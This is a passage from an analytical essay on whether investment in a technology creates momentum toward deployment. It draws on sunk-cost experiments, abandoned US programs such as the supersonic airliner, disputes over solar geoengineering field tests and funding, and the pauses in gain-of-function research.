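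Heggedal and Helland then raised a single payoff, giving a trader on the worse platform 24 points instead of 13 when that trader had two partners and no competitor. In standard theory this makes no difference, because no trader is in that position once the market settles. But the better platform's share fell below 30%. They also found that a head start for the worse platform made people less likely to leave it later, an effect Hossain and Morgan had not found.

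### Learning too late

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for a broader process in which a technology gathers skilled workers, companies, laws and equipment that all depend on it. He thought that society shapes a young technology more than the technology shapes society, and that the balance shifts as the system grows.

One of Hughes's early cases, published in 1969, is closer to the momentum claim than the keyboard example is. German chemists had learned to use hydrogen at high pressure to make ammonia, which Germany needed for explosives in the First World War. After the war, their company looked for new uses for its trained engineers and expensive plants, and it moved into methanol and then into making gasoline from coal. In the early 1930s oil was cheap and the synthetic gasoline lost money. In 1933 the company, by then part of IG Farben, accepted a price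 guarantee from the Nazi government. Hughes argued that the company's commitment to the technology helps explain why it accepted. But the government also had its own reason to make the deal, because it wanted fuel that did not depend on imports.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about timing. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and so much equipment depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies in which mistakes are cheap to correct and keeping alternatives available.

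The dilemma can support either side of the argument about research. Research can make a society dependent on a technology, which shortens the period when change is easy. But it can also provide the missing knowledge by revealing harm before many people depend on the technology, while stopping is still easy. Which effect is larger depends on the technology, because researchers can detect some dangers in a small trial, but others appear only after years of widespread use.

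### Experiments on sunk costs

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) describes the classic experiments testing Gardiner's worry about sunk costs. In one, students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ski trip to Wisconsin, that they expected to enjoy the Wisconsin trip more, and that both were on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 chose the more expensive trip.

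Arkes and Blumer also tested real behavior by selling theater season tickets at full price or at a randomly assigned discount. People who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average in the first half of the season, compared with about 3.3 for people in the two discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly in the second half.

In another experiment, students imagined running a company whose $10 million research project to build a plane invisible to radar was 90% complete when a competitor started selling a better and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have paid to finish the project. Only 10 of 60 other students would have spent their last $1 million to start such a project. Past spending also affected forecasts. On average, students gave the plane a 41% chance of financial success if the project was nearly finished and a 34% chance if it had not begun.

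The gap between 41 of 48 and 10 of 60 probably overstates the bias, because students might reasonably have doubted that $1 million would buy as good a plane as $10 million. Arkes and Blumer therefore repeated the second version with a budget of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. In that version, however, the new project cost ten times as much to complete as the old one. Neither comparison keeps both the quality of the plane and the remaining cost the same.

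The psychologist Barry Staw studied a related pattern, escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a course of action after it goes badly. In his 1976 experiment, 240 business students divided money between two parts of an imaginary company. They committed the most when an earlier choice of their own had turned out badly.

Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated this with 400 people and confirmed only part of it. Participants had $20 million to divide, and these are the average amounts, in millions, that they gave to the division that had received the earlier investment:

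| | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made it |
|---|---|---|
| Good results | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| Bad results | 8.41 | 6.99 |

People did favor their own earlier choices. These averages imply an effect of responsibility of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 in Staw's experiment. But people also responded to evidence. Both groups invested less after bad results, and those responsible for the first choice cut more, by about $3.1 million compared with $2.0 million. Dhanda and colleagues also tried and failed to replicate a later escalation study that linked the effect to fear of regret.

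Other replications also suggest that the effect is real but smaller. Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, tested 659 people on three scenarios about avoiding waste. In the first, the effect fell from 0.43 to 0.26, on a scale where 0.2 counts as small. In another, it fell from 0.23 to 0.09, on a scale where 0.1 is small. They found no support for the effect in the remaining one. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, also found support for a difference between time and money. Earlier work had suggested that people write off time more easily. The results for effort are inconsistent. FORRT's *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments*, an entry in a database of replications, records three failed attempts to find the effect, while Bogdanov (2026) reports that people who had already put in more mental effort were more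 likely to continue when the next step was demanding.

In most of these experiments, individuals made imaginary decisions in a few minutes. A large organization has more at stake, including careers, but it can also bring in people who had no part in the original choice. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who told a journalist around 1981 that "no one with any sense would abort a $2.5 billion construction project". He wanted the industry to get plants under construction before opponents could organize. In 1984 an Indiana utility abandoned its half-built Marble Hill nuclear plant after spending about $2.5 billion. On Long Island, another utility finished the Shoreham nuclear plant for roughly $6 billion, but local officials refused to approve an evacuation plan, and the plant closed without operating commercially.

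### Three programs that the US government dropped

Governments have also abandoned technologies they spent years developing. Three American programs ended at different stages, and harm played a different part in each.

The United States began work on a nuclear-powered aircraft in 1946. Engineers ran jet engines on heat from a reactor on the ground and flew a bomber that carried a working reactor, although ordinary engines powered the plane. President Kennedy canceled the program in 1961, after it had cost about $1 billion. A reactor needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, a crash could have spread radioactive material, and long-range missiles had taken over much of the aircraft's intended job. Kennedy's stated reason was that a militarily useful plane was still a remote prospect. The program shows that a government can abandon a large investment, but it provides little evidence about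 whether a government would give up a dangerous technology that worked.

The supersonic airliner is a better test because there was a close comparison. Boeing was building two prototypes, mostly with government money, when the Senate voted 51 to 46 in March 1971 to end the funding. The government had already spent nearly $1 billion, and President Nixon wanted to continue. Opponents doubted the plane would ever pay for itself. They also objected to sonic booms and airport noise, and some scientists feared damage to the upper atmosphere.

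Britain and France faced many of the same objections to Concorde but carried on, and the plane entered service in 1976. Only their two national airlines bought it. The British government had wanted to withdraw in 1964, but the treaty between the two countries had no exit clause, and ministers feared that France would take them to court. Boeing's similar project needed Congress to approve new money every year, and it was stopped. The comparison isn't perfect, because Concorde had already flown by 1971 and was cheaper to finish.

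The US biological weapons program had gone furthest before it was stopped. It began during the Second World War, and by the 1960s the military had mass-produced disease agents, tested them outdoors and stockpiled weapons. In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited the remaining research to defense. The military then destroyed the stockpile. Part of the program's main laboratory complex, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer research center, which gave some of the staff and buildings a new purpose.

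The United States gave up biological weapons that it had finished developing and could have used. This was fairly easy to do because Nixon's advisers thought that the weapons were unpredictable and added little to the nuclear arsenal, and that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly expanded its own program, so restraint by one country did not end the technology.

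In all three cases, the government also had practical reasons to doubt the technology was worth having, so these cases are weak evidence that warnings of harm alone can stop a program.

### How often do people stop?

Three cases can't show how common restraint is, and neither can longer lists, because someone who sets out to find examples of restraint will find them whether it is common or rare. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists many technologies that people have slowed or avoided despite apparent benefits, including human cloning, some genetically modified crops and nuclear power. AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded, has studied several such cases in more detail. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, is a similar survey.

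The history of successful technologies makes technology look harder to stop than it is, because a product that millions of people use is easier to notice than one that a committee quietly dropped. Suppose 100 programs receive serious warnings, and 40 go ahead while 60 stop. If a historian finds 36 of the programs that went ahead but only 12 of those that stopped, the historian will conclude that 75% went ahead, when only 40% did.

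It is also hard to decide what belongs on a list of restrained technologies. Many countries still use nuclear power, and some crops restricted in one country are common in others, so the same technology can count as restraint in one place and deployment in another. Some avoided technologies may never have been very useful. A fair count would start with a list of programs drawn up before their outcomes were known.

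Drug development comes closest to this, because companies have to register most clinical trials in advance. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), a report by the industry association BIO, covers the three phases of human testing and regulatory review from 2011 to 2020. The shares of drugs that passed each step were 52.0%, 28.9%, 57.8% and 90.6%. Multiplying these rates gives a 7.9% chance that a drug entering human trials will be approved.

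Most of the drugs that drop out are not examples of restraint. Richard Harrison counted phase 2 and phase 3 trial failures from 2013 to 2015 and found that, where the cause was known, 52% failed because the drug did not work well enough and 24% because of safety. About 42% of the drugs that entered phase 3, usually the most expensive phase, never reached an application for approval. Even so, drug companies regularly write off large investments at that point, though they always face a regulator who will judge the evidence.

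## What followed field tests of solar geoengineering?

Solar geoengineering has no equivalent of the drug regulator, and international law prohibits neither research nor deployment. Whether each outdoor test went ahead has therefore depended on funders, universities, local politicians and protesters. Researchers have been trying to test the technology outdoors since 2008, but nobody has yet deployed it on a scale that would change the climate. Their attempts are a direct test of the argument that Jamieson, Gardiner and others made.

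### Small tests and large disputes

Most research on solar geoengineering uses computer models of the climate. These simplify many processes, such as the way tiny particles change clouds, so researchers want measurements to check them against. Volcanic eruptions supply some, but nobody controls what a volcano emits, whereas scientists running a field experiment know exactly what they have added to the air. Other environmental scientists routinely run field experiments. Ecologists, for example, raise carbon dioxide levels in a small area to see how plants and animals respond.

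Field tests of solar geoengineering involve tiny amounts of material. The best-known proposal was Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). According to *SCoPEx*, a page on the solar geoengineering website SRM360, the researchers wanted to release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of particles, mostly calcium carbonate, from a balloon. Cooling the planet would take millions of tons, and one million tons is about half a billion times as much as 2 kilograms.

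Some governance experts attribute the opposition to the "symbolic act of going outside", a phrase quoted in SRM360's *Outdoor SRM Experiments*, because it makes deployment seem more real. They doubt that fear of physical damage drives the opposition. Opponents worry that the technology will weaken efforts to cut emissions, that one country will use it without asking the others, or that it is a wrongful interference with nature. A safety review of 2 kilograms of chalk addresses none of these worries, which is why Lin criticized oversight limited to physical risk.

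The tests are difficult to count because it is often unclear which activities qualify. SRM360 found nine outdoor activities up to 2025, including some that never went ahead, and considered only a few to be unambiguous solar geoengineering experiments. Between 2008 and 2010, a Russian team led by Yuri Izrael released particles in the lower atmosphere and described this as research on stratospheric cooling, though it bore little resemblance to that. In 2011, the E-PEACE project produced findings relevant to brightening clouds over the sea, but its team didn't call it geoengineering. Australian researchers spray sea salt near the Great Barrier Reef and regard this as local protection for the coral, although the same method on a larger scale could cool the planet.

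The list also includes Make Sunsets, a company that releases weather balloons containing sulfur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to the public. Because customers pay for the cooling, this is deployment rather than research, though the amounts are too small to noticeably affect the climate.

SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments Tracker* now has 14 entries, including planned and canceled tests. It covers projects that test equipment or release material outdoors to advance or deploy a method that could cool the Earth by at least 1°C. A legislature restricting outdoor experiments would have to decide whether to include work like E-PEACE, much as one regulating AI would have to decide whether a model that helps build its successor counts as deployed.

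### Three canceled experiments

The first test to be called off was planned in 2012 by a British project, Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE). The project would have sent up a balloon holding a 1-kilometer hose and sprayed water from the top, a small version of a system that might one day carry particles to the stratosphere. The ETC Group, a campaigning organization, led the opposition with support from Friends of the Earth, but SRM360 attributes the cancellation instead to the discovery that two of the researchers held a patent related to the technology. A patent gives its owners a reason to want the invention used, which is one of the pressures that the momentum argument predicts, but in this case exposing that interest stopped the test.

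SCoPEx lasted much longer. Harvard researchers proposed it in 2014, had trouble finding a company to fly the balloon, lost time to the pandemic and eventually chose Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for a first flight in 2021. That flight would have tested the equipment without releasing any particles. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, still objected. SRM360 says that the Swedish government canceled the flight, whereas Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* says that the team suspended its plans. These accounts may differ because the Swedish state owns Harvard's partner, the Swedish Space Corporation.

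In March 2024 the lead researcher, Frank Keutsch, gave up the SCoPEx experiment, saying it was time to pursue other avenues in the field. An independent advisory committee had reviewed everything from the project's engineering safety to its finances. In its final report, the committee recommended that future projects start talking to local communities as early as possible and avoid assuming what will concern them.

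Researchers from the University of Washington got slightly further. In April 2024 they began spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier, now a museum, in Alameda, California. They wanted to study marine cloud brightening, which would make low clouds over the ocean reflect more sunlight. Some residents and activists objected, and in June the city council canceled the experiment.

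These cases show that research can be stopped. They are much weaker evidence about whether findings of harm can stop it, because nobody had learned anything new about the dangers of deployment. A conflict of interest ended SPICE, and the opponents of the other two experiments would have had the same objections whatever the instruments measured.

The research community also continued after the experiments ended. Matthew Watson, who led SPICE, now runs a government-funded project at Bristol that flies drones through volcanic eruptions. David Keith, who used to run Harvard's solar geoengineering program, leads a new center at the University of Chicago, and the university's president has backed it to host ten permanent faculty. SRM360's *What's New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?* reports that the center expects $14.6 million over three years. These careers fit well with Jamieson's worry about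 a community with an interest in the technology. But a professor with a permanent job can publish unfavorable findings with less risk of losing that job.

### Ocean iron and the British pause

The dispute in Sweden prompted a defense of field research, *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* (2021), by Daniel Bodansky, a legal scholar, and Andy Parker, who runs an organization that funds solar geoengineering research in developing countries. They gave two cases in which research had not led toward deployment.

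Bodansky and Parker's first case is ocean iron fertilization, a method of removing carbon dioxide. In large parts of the ocean, a shortage of iron limits the growth of algae. Adding iron makes the algae bloom and absorb carbon dioxide, and some of that carbon sinks to the depths when they die. The oceanographer John Martin reportedly joked that half a tanker of iron would let him start an ice age. Critics warned that field trials would be the first step on a slippery slope. Researchers carried out more than a dozen trials, and the results cast doubt on how much carbon the method would store and raised concerns about side effects. Policymakers and funders turned to other methods. Bodansky and Parker cite a study in which fewer than 10% of the experts who favored a mix of carbon removal methods wanted to include iron fertilization.

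The ocean iron fertilization trials are the best example in geoengineering of research leading people away from a technology. One argument is that, without the trials, a government in a crisis might have tried the method on a large scale, believing that it worked. But the trials found both that the method was risky and that it stored little carbon. A method that stores little carbon has little to offer even if it is perfectly safe, so the case does not show what would have happened if ocean iron fertilization had worked well but been dangerous. Governments also adapted the London Convention, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, to cover ocean iron fertilization, so disappointing results were not the only obstacle.

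Stratospheric particles are unlikely to fail in the same way. Lazard (2026) writes in *Planetary Power* that large volcanic eruptions have cooled the Earth, and that in a wide range of climate models, particles start to lower the average temperature within months. The open questions are mostly about side effects, especially on regional rainfall. Bad news from this research would therefore probably be that the technology works but causes harm, which is the situation the momentum claim is about. Bodansky and Parker acknowledge that stratospheric research might turn out differently from ocean iron research. It might show that the method is safe, or only reveal more uncertainty.

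Bodansky and Parker's second case is British policy. In 2009 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, recommended spending £100 million on research into climate intervention. A parliamentary committee held an inquiry, and the government funded three projects on solar geoengineering. The projects ended in 2014, and nobody had renewed them when Bodansky and Parker wrote. Meanwhile British emissions fell by more than 30%. They also cite experiments in which reading about geoengineering made people slightly more worried about climate change. Only the end of the three projects is evidence against momentum toward deployment, because the fall in emissions and the experiments address a separate objection, that research weakens the will to cut emissions.

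Later events have weakened that part of the argument. In spring 2025, Britain's government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced a program on cooling the climate. *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026) reports that the program has £56.8 million for 22 projects, five of which involve outdoor experiments. By SRM360's count, Britain now accounts for 94% of the government money committed to solar geoengineering from 2026 onward.

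The outdoor work is moving slowly. In April 2026, two of the five projects were under way. One pumps seawater onto Arctic ice in northern Canada to thicken it, and the other continues the cloud research at the Great Barrier Reef. The teams on the other three were still looking for sites, and ARIA had not confirmed any location in Britain. Each experiment must pass several stage gates, where it must stop until a separate body decides whether it may continue. ARIA also forbids the release of toxic materials and requires that any effects disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible.

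Even so, the revival isn't good evidence for momentum. Eleven years is a long gap for a self-sustaining process, and the new money came from an agency that did not exist when the old projects ended. Symes, who directs the program, justifies it on the grounds that current policies would lead to at least 2.8°C of warming. The British case shows that a country can stop research without much difficulty and restart it just as easily when circumstances change.

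### The "uphill struggle"

A few years before Bodansky and Parker wrote, experts at a workshop in London had reached a similar conclusion. In *‘Slippery slope’ or ‘uphill struggle’?*, Bellamy and Healey (2018) describe how they divided the 16 participants into four groups for the one-day event. Each group took two of four technologies and drew up a timeline of how research might develop over the next twenty years.

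Two groups considered stratospheric particles. Both expected research to continue, mainly in computer models and studies of governance, and thought it might speed up if climate change began doing serious damage. One group found the drawbacks serious enough to rule the technology out and doubted that anyone would ever use it. The other argued that more research would increase uncertainty rather than knowledge. Both thought any deployment would probably provoke a formal international moratorium. Bellamy and Healey concluded that the field faced an "uphill struggle" and that governments should encourage research responsibly instead of mainly restraining it. They added that people should not dismiss the slippery-slope concern.

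Sixteen people can identify overlooked obstacles in a day of discussion, but their forecasts are not evidence of what will happen. Twelve of the participants worked in Britain or for British institutions, and Bellamy and Healey called for more participants from developing countries. Two of the four technologies remove carbon dioxide, so only half of the scenarios concerned solar geoengineering.

The workshop also overlooked private investment. For both methods of reflecting sunlight, the groups proposed only direct government spending as a way to encourage research. The one participant from business managed an innovation consultancy, and nobody represented investors. Within eight years, investors in a single company had put more money into solar geoengineering than any government had.

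### A company that needs a customer

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American startup, entered the field in 2023 with $15 million from Awz Ventures, an investment firm with ties to defense agencies. In October 2025 it announced another $60 million from a larger group of investors. According to SRM360's *For-Profit Startup Secures $60 Million for Climate Cooling Technology*, the company aims to be able to deploy its technology by the end of the decade and plans to earn money from government contracts.

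For its first few years, Stardust kept its technology secret and required outside scientists to sign nondisclosure agreements before studying it. In May 2026 it published six papers, most of them written with university researchers, on its particles and on ways to spread and monitor them. The particles are silica spheres half a thousandth of a millimeter across. Hiar (2026) reports in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* that the company is seeking patents on them, and that a 2023 presentation to investors proposed full-scale global deployment as soon as 2035, with revenue of about $1.5 billion a year. Stardust says the presentation no longer reflects its thinking. The company has also sought political support, according to the headline of one news report, *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months*.

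Stardust's investors have a simpler motive than sunk costs, because they make money only if somebody deploys the product. In E&E News' *Betting on climate failure, these investors could earn billions*, Ryan Orbuch of Lowercarbon Capital, which led the 2025 funding round, said that his firm would see a return only if a customer could support many years of safe deployment. Another investor acknowledged that there was no demand yet and said that the company had to create the product first to bring demand about. That would reverse the order in the hypothetical example of 100 technologies, where demand came first and led to both research and deployment.

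*Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* reports that Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, has promised that governments will decide whether and when to use the system. The promise is plausible, since the company needs governments as customers and could hardly spray the stratosphere for years against the wishes of the United States or China. But it doesn't settle who will supply the evidence governments use to decide. Shuchi Talati, who heads an organization that promotes public debate on solar geoengineering, objects that the company can't define safety by its own standards and then certify that it has met them.

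Governments may weigh even sound evidence poorly. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes two studies of hypothetical negotiations over deployment. Politics, strategic competition and national sovereignty tended to matter more than concern about the climate, and negotiators often overlooked the scientific experts. Real negotiations might go better with more at stake, but these studies are rare evidence of what decision-makers do with warnings, and they support that half of the momentum claim.

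The company's plans for outdoor tests have advanced unevenly. According to the 2023 presentation, Stardust had already tested particles outdoors at low altitude without making the tests public. The company told SRM360 that these were equipment checks with ordinary materials, such as the white smoke used in air shows, and did not count as experiments. It later planned to fly modified jets at about 18 kilometers and draw stratospheric air inside to react with the particles, so it would not have to release any. Those flights could have begun in April 2026, but SRM360's *Stardust* cites later reporting that the company has no current plans for outdoor tests. The reason isn't public, so the change could be a response to criticism, a technical decision or only a delay.

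Make Sunsets shows that a commercial motive achieves little without customers. It began releasing balloons in Baja California in 2022 and stopped working in Mexico the next year, after the government said it would prohibit geoengineering. It then continued in the United States, where it drew the attention of the Environmental Protection Agency. In December 2026, *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported that the company had enough cash left for 13 months.

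### Who is paying for the research

Money for solar geoengineering increased more than tenfold between 2020 and 2025, according to Sanborn and Sapinski (2026), whose study appeared with the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German critic of the technology. The ten largest funders on SRM360's list, counting money already spent and money promised, are these:

| Funder | Kind | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
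| Stardust's investors | Commercial | 75.0 |
| UK government | Government | 64.2 |
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | Philanthropy | 50.0 |
| Simons Foundation | Philanthropy | 50.0 |
| US government | Government | 26.5 |
| Australian government | Government | 22.6 |
| Coefficient Giving | Philanthropy | 16.7 |
| LAD Climate Fund | Philanthropy | 10.1 |
| German government | Government | 10.1 |
| Bill Gates | Philanthropy | 9.7 |

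Together they total about $335 million, of which philanthropy supplies 41%, governments 37% and Stardust's investors 22%. The field is still small. The US government spent three times as much on its nuclear aircraft before abandoning the project, and that was in 1950s dollars, which were worth much more.

The totals also obscure declining support in two countries. The US government has committed less than $400,000 for the coming years, and Australia has promised no new support for the cloud research at the Great Barrier Reef. If earlier spending built up the kind of institutional pressure that Gardiner described, these countries should show it, since they had spent the most after Britain, but neither does.

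Philanthropists, by contrast, are expanding their involvement, and some have a plan for what comes next. In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik, Iceland, for a summit on limiting catastrophic climate risks. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes it as a hesitant debut for a subject that most scientists had avoided for decades, and says participants remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, an account by Talati and a colleague who took part, reports a "palpable sense of momentum" and pressure from some participants to speed up research with fewer constraints. They warn that choices made now will shape the field well before anyone has to decide about deployment.

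The organizer was Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies (ARC), a program of the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy. Martin, Elliott and van Osdol (2026), in *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026*, describe a strategy in which philanthropists take the first risk by funding basic science and demonstrations and by shaping norms. Larger foundations follow, and eventually they push governments to provide the resources and authority that deployment would need. Martin and colleagues favor this path, which is close to the one critics fear. They say that the aim is to give society options in case it needs them, and that their programs have stage gates. The strategy is still a statement of intent and has not yet led any government to mobilize anything for deployment.

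Another nonprofit, Reflective, wants to accelerate research on stratospheric particles. Its funding rose from $1.8 million in 2024 to $7.6 million in 2026, and it has published a roadmap of 45 research activities. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) says the roadmap works backward from a decision on whether anyone could ever use the technology responsibly or the world should rule it out.

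### Bans and the campaign for non-use

Opposition has grown at the same time. Since 2023, lawmakers in 38 American states have introduced 133 bills against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both, according to the University of Houston Law Center (2026). Tennessee enacted a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida's law covers any release of chemicals into the air meant to change the weather, temperature or sunlight, so it applies to a few grams released from a balloon as well as spraying by a fleet of aircraft. The Law Center recommends permits instead of criminal bans.

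Field tests explain only a small part of this legislation. The first bills came before the Alameda experiment, and many confuse solar geoengineering with cloud seeding, used since the 1940s to produce rain, or with the secret chemicals that some people wrongly believe are in aircraft trails. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, told Levitan (2026), in *Beyond the Ban*, that the bills rested largely on misinformation. Politicians did cite the tests, however. The newsletter *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* reported that a US House committee mentioned Alameda in 2026 when it asked a federal agency about its oversight of the field. Arizona's governor vetoed a ban the same year, calling it a response to a problem that does not exist.

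The academics campaigning against solar geoengineering have different reasons. Hundreds of researchers have signed a call for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which would end public funding for developing the technology. In November 2026, an international group of scholars restated the case in a journal article. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarizes their position as no development, no outdoor experiments and no deployment, with no restrictions on ordinary climate research. Like McKinnon, they argue that only full-scale use could show what the technology would do to the climate, so no safe experiment could justify its use.

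If they are right, the usual defense of field tests is much weaker, because small tests can't provide the warnings that are supposed to stop a bad deployment. But small tests can provide some of those warnings. SCoPEx was designed partly to find out how particles would affect stratospheric chemistry, including the ozone layer, and a bad result would have been a reason to stop. An experiment with 2 kilograms of chalk can't show, however, whether deployment would change rainfall on the other side of the world.

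Most governments have taken a position between the campaign's and unrestricted development. In 2026, the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment but not on research, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)*. Delegates to the UN Environment Assembly have proposed two resolutions on solar geoengineering and adopted neither.

### Momentum, backlash or a worsening climate?

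The worsening climate explains more of the recent growth than the field tests do. In 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme acknowledged that the world will not hold warming to 1.5°C. Joshua Elliott, who directs ARC, gave the failure of existing climate policy as the reason for the summit, and ARIA gave much the same reason for its program. Stardust's investors are betting that governments will become desperate. Bellamy and Healey's participants had predicted that climate damage would speed up research. Fear of warming increases both the demand for research and the chance of deployment, which is the common cause problem again.

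But fear of warming can't be the whole explanation. The outlook has worsened for every country, yet Britain is increasing its spending while the United States has nearly stopped. National politics and the beliefs of a few wealthy donors must account for much of the pattern.

The momentum argument fits best where people's income or mission depends on deployment. Stardust is the clearest case, followed by ARC's plan to draw governments in. Research groups also survived after their experiments failed, but this is weaker support because scientists who study a real problem would likely keep studying it anyway. The argument fits governments poorly. Britain let its research lapse for eleven years, and the United States and Australia are cutting back after spending tens of millions.

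Backlash ended SCoPEx and the Alameda experiment, led Make Sunsets to leave Mexico, and produced the state bans. It makes deployment less likely, at least for now, but it does not make decisions about deployment more responsive to evidence. In the invented example of a technology with a harmful version and a good one, a ban inspired by a conspiracy theory would reduce the chance of deploying either version by the same amount.

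Backlash may also have changed who does the research. Hannah Safford, a former White House climate adviser, told Hiar that the American preference for banning over governing leaves the field open to other countries, companies and individuals. The geographer Mike Hulme blames the researchers. He called Stardust's $60 million "another ratchet in the wheel" turning toward deployment, and said that investors were using scientists' calls for more research as cover. Both accounts fit the order of events, since Stardust appeared two years after the Kiruna flight was called off and after more than a decade of academic advocacy. But neither Safford nor Hulme offers evidence that the company would not exist without the backlash or the advocacy. Stardust may itself provoke more opposition. Daniele Visioni, a climate scientist at Cornell University, expects the company to destroy public trust and so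 prevent serious research.

No solar geoengineering program has yet had to decide whether to go ahead after its own results showed that its technology would cool the planet but also do serious harm. Such a decision would test the momentum claim directly. Stardust could face one before 2030, and its investors would then have $75 million at stake and no return unless the company went ahead.

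## What did the disputes over gain-of-function research show?

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is routine, but the disputed kind may make a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread between mammals. These experiments could themselves start an epidemic, whereas disputes over geoengineering experiments are mostly about what might come later, since 2 kilograms of chalk isn't expected to damage the climate. Scientists or the US government have paused the disputed gain-of-function research three times since 2012, making it one of the few fields where people have repeatedly stopped research deliberately and then had to decide whether to restart it.

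### The bird flu papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but about half of the people known to have caught it have died. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, funded both projects. The public dispute began only after the teams had finished the work and sent their papers to journals.

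In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Three months later it reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers had come out in full by June 2012.

Before the board reversed its position, Fouchier explained that the virus was less deadly to ferrets infected through the air than many people had assumed, and officials argued that the details would help countries watch for dangerous strains. The board also learned that the government had no workable way to give the missing details only to the people who needed them. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH that officials had set up the meeting to get the result they wanted. The reversal was partly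 a response to evidence, but the board also lacked a practical alternative to publication.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. Work did not resume until 2013, according to The Verge's *White House halts research into super strains of infectious diseases* (2014). The moratorium was voluntary and had no list of projects, so nobody can say how many it stopped. The researchers also decided when to end it. In January 2013, a slightly different group of 40 researchers wrote that the pause had served its purpose and that work should restart wherever governments had settled their safety rules. The US government finished its rules the next month. By August, Fouchier, Kawaoka and others were proposing similar experiments on H7N9, another bird flu virus, which had begun killing people in China.

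### The funding pause of 2014

The next pause came from the government, after two laboratory safety failures in the summer of 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had potentially exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox were found in a storeroom on the NIH campus. In October, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments* reports that the White House also asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily, regardless of who funded them. Kawaoka told reporters that he would start no new projects and hoped for "an eventual resolution", according to MPR News' *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014).

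Francis Collins, then director of NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects. NIH exempted ten of them before the pause ended, five on influenza and five on MERS. The other 11 had to wait, change their methods or give up. Scientists had organized on both sides by then. Scientists for Science argued that laboratories could do the work safely, while the Cambridge Working Group wanted it curtailed until somebody had compared its risks and benefits.

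CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research* reports that NIH said the pause would last until the advisory board and the National Research Council had been consulted. In 2016, after a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, the board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was worrying enough to need extra oversight. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017), added another layer of review for the riskiest grants.

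Under the new framework, known as P3CO, a panel at the US health department examined proposals for research likely to create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. It could recommend funding if the benefits justified the risk and no safer method would answer the same question. In 2018 the department approved work by Kawaoka and Fouchier, and the public learned of the approval from a news report the following year. The panel saw only the proposals that funding agencies chose to send it, and by 2021 it had reviewed only three. Critics complained that the reviews were largely secret and did not cover research that the US government did not fund, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times*.

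### From review to prohibition

The Covid-19 pandemic made these arguments much more political. Some people believe the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, where NIH had helped fund research on bat coronaviruses. Others think the evidence points to infected animals. If a laboratory was the source, Covid-19 would be by far the worst known research accident, but the question is still open.

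In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy that put more experiments under special review. The policy was still narrower than a 2023 proposal that had alarmed many scientists (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. Funding agencies would also still decide which experiments qualified for the toughest scrutiny (Reason, 2025).

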